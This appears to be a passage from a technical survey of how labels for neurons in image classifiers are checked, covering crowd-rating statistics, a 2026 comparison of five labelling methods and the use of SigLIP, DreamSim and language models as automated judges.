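| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |

A majority vote counts both of the last two rows as a definite yes, although the concept is probably absent when only two raters report it. In the lizard example, with three workers judging every image, the Bayesian values correlate only weakly with the truth, at 0.12, but this is better than the majority vote's 0.07.

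Values of β from 0.02 to 0.2 worked about equally well in the validation test, because correlation does not depend on the overall scale of the numbers.

SigLIP can help more by providing a separate starting probability for each image. Two yes votes out of three raise a 50 percent chance of a lizard to 77 percent, but three yes votes raise a 0.1 percent chance only to about 4 percent. This removes most of the false marks on images that obviously contain no lizard.

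When the starting probability comes from SigLIP, it can outweigh the answers of three people who all agree. Unlike guided sampling, this version makes SigLIP's estimate part of the result, which is then no longer a purely human judgement. A labelling method that also uses SigLIP to choose its labels could benefit if it shares SigLIP's mistakes. The researchers report results with both kinds of starting probability, and the fixed β is better for learning what people think.

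Both versions assume that raters err equally often on every image. The researchers also tried a more realistic model, with a separate error rate for each image and concept, but it did slightly worse. They suggest that nine votes may be too few to estimate so many rates.

According to *Beyond Top Activations*, Bayesian aggregation cuts the number of raters needed per image to about a third. Together, the two remedies cut the cost by a factor of about 40 compared with random sampling and majority votes. In a simulation with a 23 percent error rate, aggregation alone needed 25 times as many judgements as the combination.

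The main study used 180 images per label and three raters per image, for a total cost of $2,160 for 1,000 labels. Without the two remedies, the same accuracy would have cost about $90,000. Three raters per image was among the best choices at this budget, though adding raters would have been worthwhile with a larger one.

A score from 540 judgements is still rough. Based on the validation test, the researchers expected its average error to be about 25 percent of the true correlation when they used the fixed β, and about 20 percent when they used SigLIP's starting probabilities. For a label with a true correlation of 0.20, the score would typically be off by 0.04 or 0.05. Averages over 100 neurons are more reliable, so the study is better suited to comparing methods than to deciding whether a particular label is right.

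### How closely the raters agreed

The researchers measured agreement between raters with Fleiss's kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971. It corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

*P* is the probability that two raters give the same answer about an image, averaged over the images. *P<sub>e</sub>* is the probability that they would agree if both answered at random with the same overall share of yes answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

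Kappa's correction for chance agreement is large when most answers are "no". Two raters who each mark a random 20 percent of the images will agree, on average, on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68 percent of them. If real raters who mark images at the same rate agree on 80 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

| Raters | Neurons | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the authors | ten validation neurons | 0.774 |
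| Crowd | ten validation neurons | 0.395 |
| Crowd, main study | ResNet-50 | 0.274 |
| Crowd, main study | vision transformer | 0.191 |

The first two rows cover the same neurons and labels. If the labels had been very ambiguous, the authors would have disagreed too, so much of the crd's disagreement must come from inattention or lack of knowledge. The comparison probably exaggerates this somewhat, because the authors designed the task and may have shared an understanding of borderline cases that the workers had no way of knowing.

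Kappa also gives an idea of how much rater quality matters. When everyone marks about the same share of images, kappa is close to the correlation between two raters' answers. By the noise ceiling formula, a perfect label could then correlate at 0.81 with the average of three crowd workers on the validation neurons, and at 0.88 with a single author. Matching one author would take the average of five or six workers.

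Even that may be optimistic, because the workers' errors don't seem to be independent. If each worker erred at random on 23 percent of the images, kappa could be at most 0.29, even if half of the images showed the named thing. The observed kappa was 0.395, so probably either workers tended to make mistakes on the same images, or one kind of mistake, such as overlooking the thing, was much more common than the other. Shared mistakes would make three yes votes weaker evidence than the Bayesian formula assumes.

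Some of those images may have been ambiguous. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues tested five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", and workers erred only 13 percent of the time. The later test used ten neurons, and workers erred 23 percent of the time. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but the gap is consistent with errors depending on the concept as well as the worker. Even 13 percent is too high for the simple approach, because if 50 of 50,000 images show lizards, one worker's marks would correlate with the truth at only 0.07.

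Agreement was lower in the main study, where software had written the labels. MAIA sometimes produced the label "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't name anything a worker could look for in a photograph. But a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that the labels were unclear. If each worker misjudged 23 percent of the images at random, kappa would be 0.29 when half of the images showed the named thing and 0.13 when a tenth did. Labels that fit few of the selected images would therefore lower kappa even if everybody understood them.

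Workers could only select an image or leave it unselected, so a blank could mean "no", "I can't tell" or "I didn't look". The researchers suggest that letting raters express uncertainty might improve the validation test. It would also show which labels are unclear to attentive raters.

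## 2026: which methods did best when people judged the whole range

*Beyond Top Activations* used guided sampling and Bayesian aggregation to compare five labelling methods. The researchers randomly chose 100 neurons from the last block of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last MLP layer of ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. Both networks were trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

Testing every known method with people would have cost too much, so the researchers first scored seven methods automatically, using SigLIP in place of human raters, and dropped the two weakest, Network Dissection and MILAN. The human study then tested CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA, Linear Explanations and INVERT.

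### How Linear Explanations and INVERT choose a label

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. SigLIP first estimates how likely each image is to show each concept in a list that combines ImageNet's category names, the Broden labels and about 6,800 English nouns. A regression then selects at most ten of these concepts and weights them to best predict the neuron's activation on all the images.

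The human study allowed only one concept per label. In a regression with a single concept and a constant, the average squared error that remains is

$$\sigma_a^2\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where σ<sub>a</sub> is the standard deviation of the activation and ρ is its correlation with the estimated presence of the concept. The error is smallest for the concept with the strongest correlation. Linear Explanations therefore optimises nearly the same number that the study measures, except that SigLIP, not a person, judges what is in the picture.

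INVERT, from *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023), picks the concept whose images the neuron's activation best separates from all others, as measured by AUC. It uses images that people have already labelled, so it needs no image-text model. Its vocabulary is the 1,000 ImageNet categories and 473 broader terms, such as "truck", from the dictionary database WordNet. On the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right category 73 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 20 percent for Network Dissection.

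A label can have a high AUC even if it covers only a small part of what a neuron responds to. If the invented dog neuron fires slightly more strongly on poodles than on other breeds, "poodle" and "dog" both have an AUC of exactly 1, although "poodle" has a correlation of 0.45 and "dog" has a correlation of 1. Bykov and colleagues found that the concept with the highest AUC is usually a single ImageNet category, which covers 0.1 percent of the images. INVERT can require a label to cover more images, but this lowers the AUC. For one neuron in ResNet-18, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covered 0.3 percent of the images and had an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required at least 1 percent, the best label combined broader terms for vehicles and had an AUC of 0.82.

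### The scores

The table gives the average correlation between activation and concept presence, with standard errors. The "people only" columns use the fixed starting probability of 5 percent, and the "with SigLIP" columns use SigLIP's estimate for each image.

| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ViT, people only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 ± 0.011 | 0.102 ± 0.012 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.245 ± 0.021 |
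| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 ± 0.009 | 0.093 ± 0.014 | 0.136 ± 0.008 | 0.157 ± 0.017 |
| INVERT | 0.098 ± 0.010 | 0.064 ± 0.014 | 0.147 ± 0.005 | 0.117 ± 0.020 |
| MAIA | 0.088 ± 0.010 | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.126 ± 0.017 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 ± 0.008 | 0.069 ± 0.013 | 0.118 ± 0.007 | 0.090 ± 0.015 |

Averaged over the two networks, Linear Explanations scores 0.213 with SigLIP and 0.114 with people only. The corresponding scores are 0.146 and 0.098 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.132 and 0.081 for INVERT, 0.113 and 0.072 for MAIA, and 0.104 and 0.085 for Describe-and-Dissect.

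Linear Explanations comes first and CLIP-Dissect second on both averages. The order of the other three is less certain, because Describe-and-Dissect is last with SigLIP but third without it. An earlier version of the study, with 90 images per label and two raters per image, also put Linear Explanations first and CLIP-Dissect second, with the other three almost level.

More computation did not produce better labels. On one graphics card, labelling all 2,048 neurons of the ResNet-50 layer would take about 255 hours with MAIA, about 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect, about an hour with either Linear Explanations or INVERT, and five minutes with CLIP-Dissect.

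### Why Describe-and-Dissect lost its lead

In the rating study by Bai and colleagues, raters scored Describe-and-Dissect well above CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, 4.15 to 3.67. When the 2026 scores use only human judgments, the two methods are nearly tied on that network, at 0.101 and 0.102. Describe-and-Dissect has clearly lost its lead, but it ranks last only when SigLIP's estimates are included.

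*Beyond Top Activations* offers two reasons for the weak results of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA. Both methods concentrate on the images that activate a neuron most, which produces labels that are too specific. Their labels also vary more in quality from neuron to neuron.

Two neurons in the same ResNet-50 layer show how the first problem arises. Oikarinen and Weng sorted each neuron's images by activation and checked which categories appeared at each level. Neuron 140 responds to different kinds of bird at different strengths, so a label based on its top images would probably be too narrow. Neuron 136 fires most strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. The existing methods Oikarinen and Weng tried described the snow but not the dogs.

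They also measured how much the rest of the range affects the network's performance. They set the activation of each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, a neuron's top 15 images accounted for 0.26 percent of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5 percent and the top tenth for 31 percent. An image in the top 15 has about nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are too few to make up much of the total. The total may overstate the importance of weak activations because it sums absolute changes, so thousands of tiny changes count even if they neither help nor harm the classifier overall.

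However, concentrating on top images doesn't fully explain the results, because a method's formula matters too. CLIP-Dissect came second, although it also bases its labels mainly on the top 100 images, 0.2 percent of the set. The study's project page describes Linear Explanations as the only tested method optimised for the entire range of activations, but INVERT's AUC also uses every image, and INVERT did worse than CLIP-Dissect on average.

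The published figures give little support to the second reason. With 100 neurons per network, the standard deviation of the scores is ten times the standard error. For ResNet-50 with SigLIP, the standard deviation is about 0.07 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.08 for MAIA, CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations. The labels from language models were worse on average, but their scores were not more spread out. MAIA was inconsistent in a different way, returning no label on the first run for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the 100 ViT neurons.

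A written label can still beat every entry in a word list. For neuron 1126 of ResNet-50, the best of the five labels was MAIA's "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", which no method that chooses from a list could have produced. Labels of this kind may have been at a disadvantage with the raters, though. The task form published in the earlier version of the study told workers to select all images that "contain" the label, for example "ground beetle", and to look up words they didn't know. This wording suits named objects better than descriptions like MAIA's.

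The study also used modest language models. To save money, the researchers ran Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They argue that this did no harm, because the older Llama 2 had done better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the method's original tests. For MAIA they used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which was cheaper and better than the GPT-4V used in the original study. They did not repeat the comparison with a newer model. MAIA has to plan experiments, write working code and interpret pictures, so it would probably gain more from a 2026 model than CLIP-Dissect or INVERT, which use no language model of this kind. The result is therefore good evidence about MAIA with a 2024 model, but it only weakly supports conclusions about agentic methods in general.

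The choice of neurons may also have affected the results. All 200 come from late layers of ImageNet classifiers, where neurons often respond to categories named in ImageNet, such as animal species. INVERT's vocabulary consists of these names, and the word list of Linear Explanations includes them. The researchers suggest that methods based on Broden could do better on early layers or scene classifiers, and that methods based on language models could do better on features from sparse autoencoders, because the top images for those features may describe them more completely.

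### SigLIP's part in the winner's score

The researchers used SigLIP to produce the concept estimates for Linear Explanations, to score methods when selecting them for the human study, to guide image sampling and, in half of the results, to set the starting probabilities.

Oikarinen and Weng had warned in 2024 that the same model should not both produce and test labels, because a label based on the model's error would still score well. They used a smaller version of SigLIP to produce the labels and a larger one to test them.

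It is unclear whether the 2026 study used separate versions of SigLIP to choose labels and to evaluate them. The larger version scored the methods in the preliminary round, while the smaller one guided the sampling and supplied the starting probabilities. According to the study's technical details, methods guided by SigLIP used the larger version, so the same model would have chosen the labels and scored them in the preliminary round. But the study's automatic scores for Linear Explanations with several concepts are identical to those of 2024, when the smaller version chose the labels. If the 2026 study also used the smaller version for this, the starting probabilities came from the model that had chosen the winning labels.

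The preliminary round probably did little to distort the results. It could remove competing methods but not raise the winner's score with human raters. Network Dissection and MILAN, the methods it removed, scored only 0.03 and 0.02 on the ViT, against 0.30 for Linear Explanations. Both were designed for neurons that produce a grid of activations, which the ViT neurons don't. The sampling is also a minor concern, because the weights correct for SigLIP's choice of images.

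The starting probabilities are a bigger problem. Suppose a neuron detects blue, but SigLIP misclassifies blue walls as underwater scenes, so Linear Explanations labels the neuron "underwater". For a picture of a blue wall, SigLIP's starting probability might be 90 percent. If two of three raters then say the picture isn't underwater, the combined estimate is still 73 percent, and the wrong label would get credit for an image most raters rejected. With the fixed starting probability, the estimate would be less than 2 percent.

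Without SigLIP's estimates, the winner's lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant. The published p-values are 0.06 for ResNet-50 and 0.43 for the ViT. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a difference significant when it is below 0.05. A two-sided test using the means and standard errors in the table gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.65, which are also not significant. The winner's lead over the other three methods is significant on both networks even without SigLIP's estimates, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.043.

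The test may be too weak. It treats two methods' scores as if they came from different neurons, although all five methods labelled the same ones. Comparing the scores neuron by neuron would remove the variation between easy and hard neurons and could detect smaller differences between methods.

On the ViT, SigLIP's estimates increase the lead over CLIP-Dissect from 0.008 to 0.088. Shared mistakes would have this effect, but so would a legitimate correction, and the averages can't distinguish between them. SigLIP's estimates remove many of the false marks that lower the scores of rare concepts, so a method that correctly chooses rare concepts would gain more than one that chooses common ones.

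To test the ranking, the researchers replaced SigLIP's starting probabilities with those of SigLIP 2, a larger and newer model. The averages barely changed, with 0.219 for Linear Explanations and 0.155 for CLIP-Dissect, but this is only a partial test because two models from the same family may well share mistakes. The researchers also tried CLIP and DINOv3 as guides for the sampling and as sources of starting probabilities, but they report only the effect on accuracy in the validation test, not on the ranking of the methods. A simple majority vote is a more informative check because it uses no starting probabilities. Linear Explanations again came first on both networks, with 0.122 against 0.098 for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50 and 0.121 against 0.104 on the ViT.

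The researchers also repeated Bai and colleagues' experiment, which used the labels of the ResNet-50 layer to find neurons that recognise categories from other image sets. This test used neither raters nor SigLIP as a judge. The table gives the average AUC.

| Image set | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
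| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations is ahead on all three sets, though by only 0.001 on Places365. The results match the researchers' ranking on the two CIFAR sets but not on Places365, where INVERT falls behind Describe-and-Dissect, possibly because INVERT's ImageNet vocabulary has few words for scenes. The researchers still read the results as confirming their ranking. The test favours labels that look like category names, and Linear Explanations chooses its labels from a list full of them.

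Linear Explanations is probably the best of the five methods, because it leads on both networks under every way of combining the votes. There is good evidence that it beats INVERT, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect. It likely beats CLIP-Dissect too, but its advantage may be small, and the large gap between their headline averages is not a reliable measure of it. The research group that ran the comparison helped create Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, so it had no simple interest in this ranking.

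### What an average of 0.2 means

Even the best method, with a correlation of 0.213, explains less than 5 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation.

Rater error accounts for some of this. The average error in the validation test was 20 percent, and if every score were too low by that much, the true average would be about 0.27. The errors may have been larger in the main study, because the raters agreed less, but they would have to be several times larger for the true average to be good.

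Limiting each label to one concept also lowers the scores. In the automatic test, Linear Explanations' score rose from 0.24 to 0.38 on ResNet-50 when it could use several concepts per neuron (4.7 on average). On the ViT, its score rose from 0.30 to 0.35, with an average of 1.8 concepts. These longer descriptions are harder to read, and even those scoring 0.38 explain only about 14 percent of the variation.

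Polysemantic neurons lower the scores further, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that superposition can undermine explanations of individual neurons. If a neuron fires equally on *k* unrelated and equally rare things, a label that perfectly names one of them has a correlation of about 1/√*k*, which is 0.71 for two things and 0.5 for four. A score of 0.213 would require about 22 such things, so this simple kind of polysemanticity is unlikely to be the only cause of a score that low.

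Another cause of low correlations is that many neurons are always at least slightly active. Suppose lizards appear in one image in 1,000, and a neuron's average activation on those images is five standard deviations above its average on the others. The neuron would be an excellent lizard detector, with an AUC above 0.999 if the activations are normally distributed. Yet the correlation for "lizard" would be only about 0.16, because the label explains none of the variation in activation across the other 999 images. A label can therefore have a low correlation even when it is correct about the neuron's strongest responses, because it is incomplete about the rest.

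Oikarinen and Weng list three possible causes of low automatic scores: the neurons may have no simple meaning, the labels may be poor, or the model that predicts activations from the labels may be inaccurate. They expect better labels and models to help, but believe much of the difficulty comes from the neurons themselves.

The two networks in the human study fit that view. In ResNet-50, the researchers saw no neuron with a very high score. They attribute this to neurons that are active on many images and respond to several things, such as neuron 108, which fires on both trains and invertebrates. In the ViT, several neurons scored above 0.5, including one that seems to fire only on Alpine ibex and mountain goats. With SigLIP's estimates, the winning method's scores on the ViT average 0.245 with a standard deviation of about 0.21, so a short label describes some neurons well but many hardly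 at all.

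## 2023 to 2026: models take the place of human raters

Even with guided sampling and Bayesian aggregation, human ratings cost about $2 per label. Checking one label for each of the 2,048 neurons in one ResNet-50 layer would cost more than $4,000 for each labelling method. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the raters with models. To test whether a model answers as people would, they first needed a large collection of human answers.

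### Predicting activations without a label

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected human judgments to study whether larger models and training sets make individual neurons easier to understand. In a task without words, Mechanical Turk workers saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it very little. They then saw two new photographs and picked the one they thought would activate the neuron more. Guessing would be right half the time.

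The design avoids disputes over wording, since a worker who thinks "brown snakes" and another who thinks "long, thin objects" may well pick the same photograph. A high score means that people can see what a neuron's images have in common, but a labelling method could still describe it wrongly, so the score doesn't measure the accuracy of a label.

The study covered 767 neurons from nine models, with about 30 workers per neuron. Workers chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model when the examples were photographs, and less often when the examples were artificial images optimised to excite the neuron. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million images. None was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were slightly harder to understand.

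The 80 percent accuracy applies only to the most extreme photographs. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply, and with artificial examples it fell almost to chance. Only 10,000 of a million photographs lie above the 99th percentile, so the new photographs still drew some of the neuron's stronger responses. Neurons that were easy in the first version were not reliably easy in the harder one.

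The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair, because a neuron might respond to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else below it. They found that activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, and concluded that the photographs probably reflect the same behaviour. But activations can taper off smoothly even when what the neuron responds to changes. For example, neuron 136 of ResNet-50 fires most strongly on snow and more weakly on dogs, and its distribution could easily be smooth.

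Human answers of this kind are expensive. The study collected more than 130,000 responses and excluded about 57,000 of them, some 10,600 only because the worker had taken part before. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would have cost about $25,000. The researchers published the answers so that others could develop an automatic measure. They also tried two simple measures, how concentrated a neuron's activation was in one part of the picture and how rarely the neuron fired, but neither predicted how well people understood it.

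### An image-similarity model takes the same test

In the workshop paper *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel (2024) presented an automated substitute for human raters. The fuller conference version is *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel). Their Machine Interpretability Score replaces the human rater with DreamSim, a model that rates how alike two images look and was fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity.

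For each of the two new photographs, a program computes the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Let Δ<sub>+</sub> be the result for the photograph that really does activate the neuron strongly, and Δ<sub>−</sub> the result for the other. The probability of a correct choice is

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

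and the neuron's score is the average of *p* over 20 such pairs. The constant α sets how confident the model is. The researchers fitted it to human answers for 5 percent of the neurons and report a value of 0.16. That can't be a multiplier if the similarities are ordinary cosines between −1 and 1, because *p* would then never exceed 0.66, and the published scores reach 0.99. The difference is probably divided by 0.16 instead. On that reading, if Δ<sub>+</sub> is 0.2 and Δ<sub>−</sub> is −0.1, the model has an 87 percent chance of choosing correctly.

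The scores, averaged for each of the nine models, correlated with human accuracy at 0.98, with some models tested under several conditions. The correlation for individual neurons was 0.80, but noise in the human answers limits how high any method can score. A neuron that 80 percent of all workers would get right can easily score anywhere from 66 to 94 percent in a sample of 30. Zimmermann and colleagues put the noise ceiling at 0.82, so these data could barely show whether another substitute for human raters was better.

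They also predicted how accurate workers would be on new neurons before collecting the answers. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave them to 236 workers. They predicted 99 percent accuracy for the easy neurons and about 60 percent for the hard ones, and the workers' accuracy was close to both. The correlation across these neurons was 0.85. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.80, because choosing extreme cases raises a correlation. The successful prediction is still better evidence than a good fit to existing data would be.

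Without human raters, the researchers scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. They estimate that using people would have cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet again had the highest score. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5 between accuracy and score.

DreamSim only compares pictures, so its scores can't show whether a label is correct. The neuron that CLIP-Dissect labelled "underwater" could get a high score even if it detects blue. A high score can also reflect a very simple feature. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet, the average score peaked at around 0.93 after the first pass and then declined. They suspect that the network first learns easily recognised features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

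### SigLIP against the crowd

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested SigLIP as a substitute for human raters on the ten neurons of their validation test, where they knew the right answers. SigLIP alone estimated a label's activation correlation about as accurately as 800 human ratings alone, or 100 human ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates. Processing all 50,000 images took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and the results can be reused for any number of labels.

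The researchers base their advice on how many ratings per label a study can afford. The costs below use their price of $0.004 per rating.

| Ratings per label | Cost per label | Most accurate choice |
|---|---|---|
| under 100 | under $0.40 | SigLIP alone |
| 100 to 1,000 | $0.40 to $4 | people combined with SigLIP |
| over 1,000 | over $4 | people alone |

The pattern makes sense because people and SigLIP make different kinds of error. The effects of careless answers and unlucky samples average out as ratings accumulate, but SigLIP makes the same mistakes however often it runs. Noise in the human answers is therefore the bigger problem until there are many ratings, when SigLIP's mistakes matter more because including its estimates pulls the result towards them.

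The main study collected 540 ratings per label. The researchers expected an average error of 25 percent from people alone and 20 percent when SigLIP was also used. By the comparison above, the error of SigLIP alone should lie between the two. Paying $2.16 per label therefore improved accuracy by less than five percentage points over using SigLIP alone, which is nearly free, and the scores from people alone were probably less accurate than SigLIP's. Those scores are still useful because only they can reveal a mistake SigLIP makes consistently.

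The figure of 800 ratings probably overstates the value of SigLIP's scores. For the validation test, the researchers deliberately chose ImageNet categories with clear meanings, which often appear in web captions like those SigLIP learned from. ImageNet's answer key may also have favored SigLIP. It usually assigns one category to each photograph, so a worker who notices a lizard at the edge of a picture of something else gets marked wrong. SigLIP matches the label to the picture as a whole and is probably less likely to lose points this way. For labels that describe textures, shapes or parts of objects, 800 ratings may well be more informative than SigLIP's score.

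*CoSy* uses an image generator to make pictures from each label, then compares the neuron's activation on those pictures with its activation on ordinary photographs, so no person or model has to judge photographs. For output neurons, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. MILAN's labels for hidden neurons scored poorly, probably in part because the generator is bad at drawing abstract labels such as "white areas".

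### Language models write the labels and test them

By 2026, researchers were also using language models for both jobs: one model writes a label, then the same model or another one uses it to predict activations. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this procedure from research on language models to features of sparse autoencoders trained on image models. It has four main steps:

1. LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, divides each picture into a grid of 16 cells and captions every cell.
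2. Gemma, a language model from Google, reads the captions for five strongly activating pictures, along with the feature's activation in each cell, and writes a one-sentence label.
3. Gemma then reads the captions for ten other pictures, five strongly activating and five random, and uses the label to predict the activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.

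Gemma is not given any images. The captions carry information, because shuffling them at random reduced the average score to about zero. The average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset.

A low average score is hard to interpret because, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, such scores depend both on how interpretable a feature is and on how well the models write and apply its label. The choice of model can make a large difference. With the same image model, autoencoder and dataset, Chiaburu and colleagues got an average of 0.20 using a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma and 0.35 using a twelve-billion-parameter version. They acknowledge that caption errors can also lower the score.

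The choice of pictures is also a problem, because correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random images had already failed the extra labels test. If a feature fires only on fire engines and Gemma labels it "trucks", the label loses points only when one of the five random pictures shows another kind of truck. Predicting each cell separately helps to distinguish the truck from the road, but it doesn't help to distinguish a fire engine from other trucks.

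The researchers checked this method against people in the small survey on "branches" and "water", keeping the 16 of 21 participants who had given reasonably specific descriptions. Gemma's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.66 and 0.88, above the participants' averages, but this doesn't show that Gemma and people find the same pictures easy or hard. Over 14 pictures, Gemma's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong.

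The two features were also unusually easy. Gemma's average for features from the same autoencoder and dataset was 0.35, although this was measured on a finer scale of activations. The survey is reasonable evidence that Gemma can judge features with obvious meanings, but it didn't test the many features to which the method gives low scores.

Two related papers rely even less on people. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) and *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) study features in the language-model part of systems that answer questions about pictures. GPT-4o-mini receives the picture-and-question pairs that activate a feature most and writes a short description of the feature. An F1-score measures how well the description classifies held-out examples. Both papers show the same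 feature, described as "facing direction relations", with an F1 of 0.8. That score means little without the share of held-out examples that activate the feature. If half of them do, answering "yes" every time already gives an F1 of 0.67.

Both groups say they lightly reviewed the labels by hand, but neither reports in its main text how many labels the reviewers rejected or how often they disagreed. Batra and colleagues present the labels as a qualitative check, not a main result.

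Their experiments on removing features provide some independent evidence. When they removed a feature associated with "right side of" from PaliGemma 2, a multimodal model, its accuracy fell by 30.6 percentage points on selected questions about spatial relations and didn't change on questions about other relations, such as "wears" or "holds". The feature clearly matters for spatial questions, but the researchers selected the test questions from the examples that activate it most, so the drop is weak evidence that it represents exactly "right side of".

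Models have also taken over judging whether a neuron responds to one thing or several, a step that usually comes before labelling. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a vision-language model to make this judgement and write a short description from a neuron's 20 top-activating images, with heat maps of the activation. Like a human rater, the model could easily miss a second meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

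### How far the models can be trusted

Lower cost is the best-supported argument for automated judges, and consistency is a more complicated one. A model with fixed settings should give the same answer every time, while the crowd workers in *Beyond Top Activations* often disagreed, but different models may also disagree with each other. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that explains features of language models, and a model judge provides some of the agent's scores. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol judged the explanations of 250 features from the same evidence, they reached the same pass-or-fail decision 87.1 percent of the time on one score and 80.4 percent on another.

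The system agreed better with people, matching the pass-or-fail decisions of two human annotators on 95 and 92.5 percent of 40 features. The annotators matched each other on 92.5 percent. Such percentages can be high by chance, since two judges who each passed 90 percent of explanations at random would agree 82 percent of the time. The rank correlations between the system's scores and the annotators' ratings, 0.81 and 0.78, are more convincing. However, all of these features respond to text, so the results don't show how well a model can judge pictures.

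The argument from domain knowledge has the least direct support. Crowd workers often can't tell similar species apart, and SigLIP recognises most ImageNet categories very well, so a model may already judge a label such as "English setter" more accurately than they do. The same may not be true of medical images. Meissen and colleagues used a multimodal model to judge labels for microscope pictures of tissue, but only a comparison with pathologists could show whether such a model is accurate enough.

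The main argument against automated judges is that they may make the same mistakes as the labeller. This may have happened in the ranking of labelling methods, where SigLIP's estimates widened the lead of a method that SigLIP had guided. The caption-based procedure is even more vulnerable to this problem. If LLaVA describes every large blue area as water, Gemma can label a blue-detecting feature "water" and still predict its activation correctly on a blue wall, because Gemma receives only the caption, which also says "water".

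A model can also agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still change a study's conclusion. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the vision-language model Qwen3.6 with human annotators on pictures from experiments with an image generator. The model and the annotators judged what the pictures contained, such as whether a reflection had disappeared, rather than judging labels. In four of the five experiments that had three annotators, the model agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

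Other results were less reassuring. In an experiment with one annotator, the model judged that the reflection had gone in 16 of 85 pictures, while the annotator judged that it had gone in 44. In an experiment on colour, the annotators' labels showed a statistically significant difference of 7.9 percentage points, but the model's labels showed a difference of only 2.5 points, which was not significant. Having the model judge more pictures doesn't average out errors that mostly go in one direction.

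Two automatic scores can disagree even when each has matched human judgments in a test. Chiaburu and colleagues computed the image-similarity score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* alongside their own prediction score for the 27 combinations, and found no correlation between the two. On one image model, the original neurons had the higher similarity score (0.060 against 0.050), but the autoencoder's features had the higher prediction score (0.35 against 0.28). The scores can differ because the similarity score measures whether images look alike, while the prediction score measures whether a sentence predicts activations.
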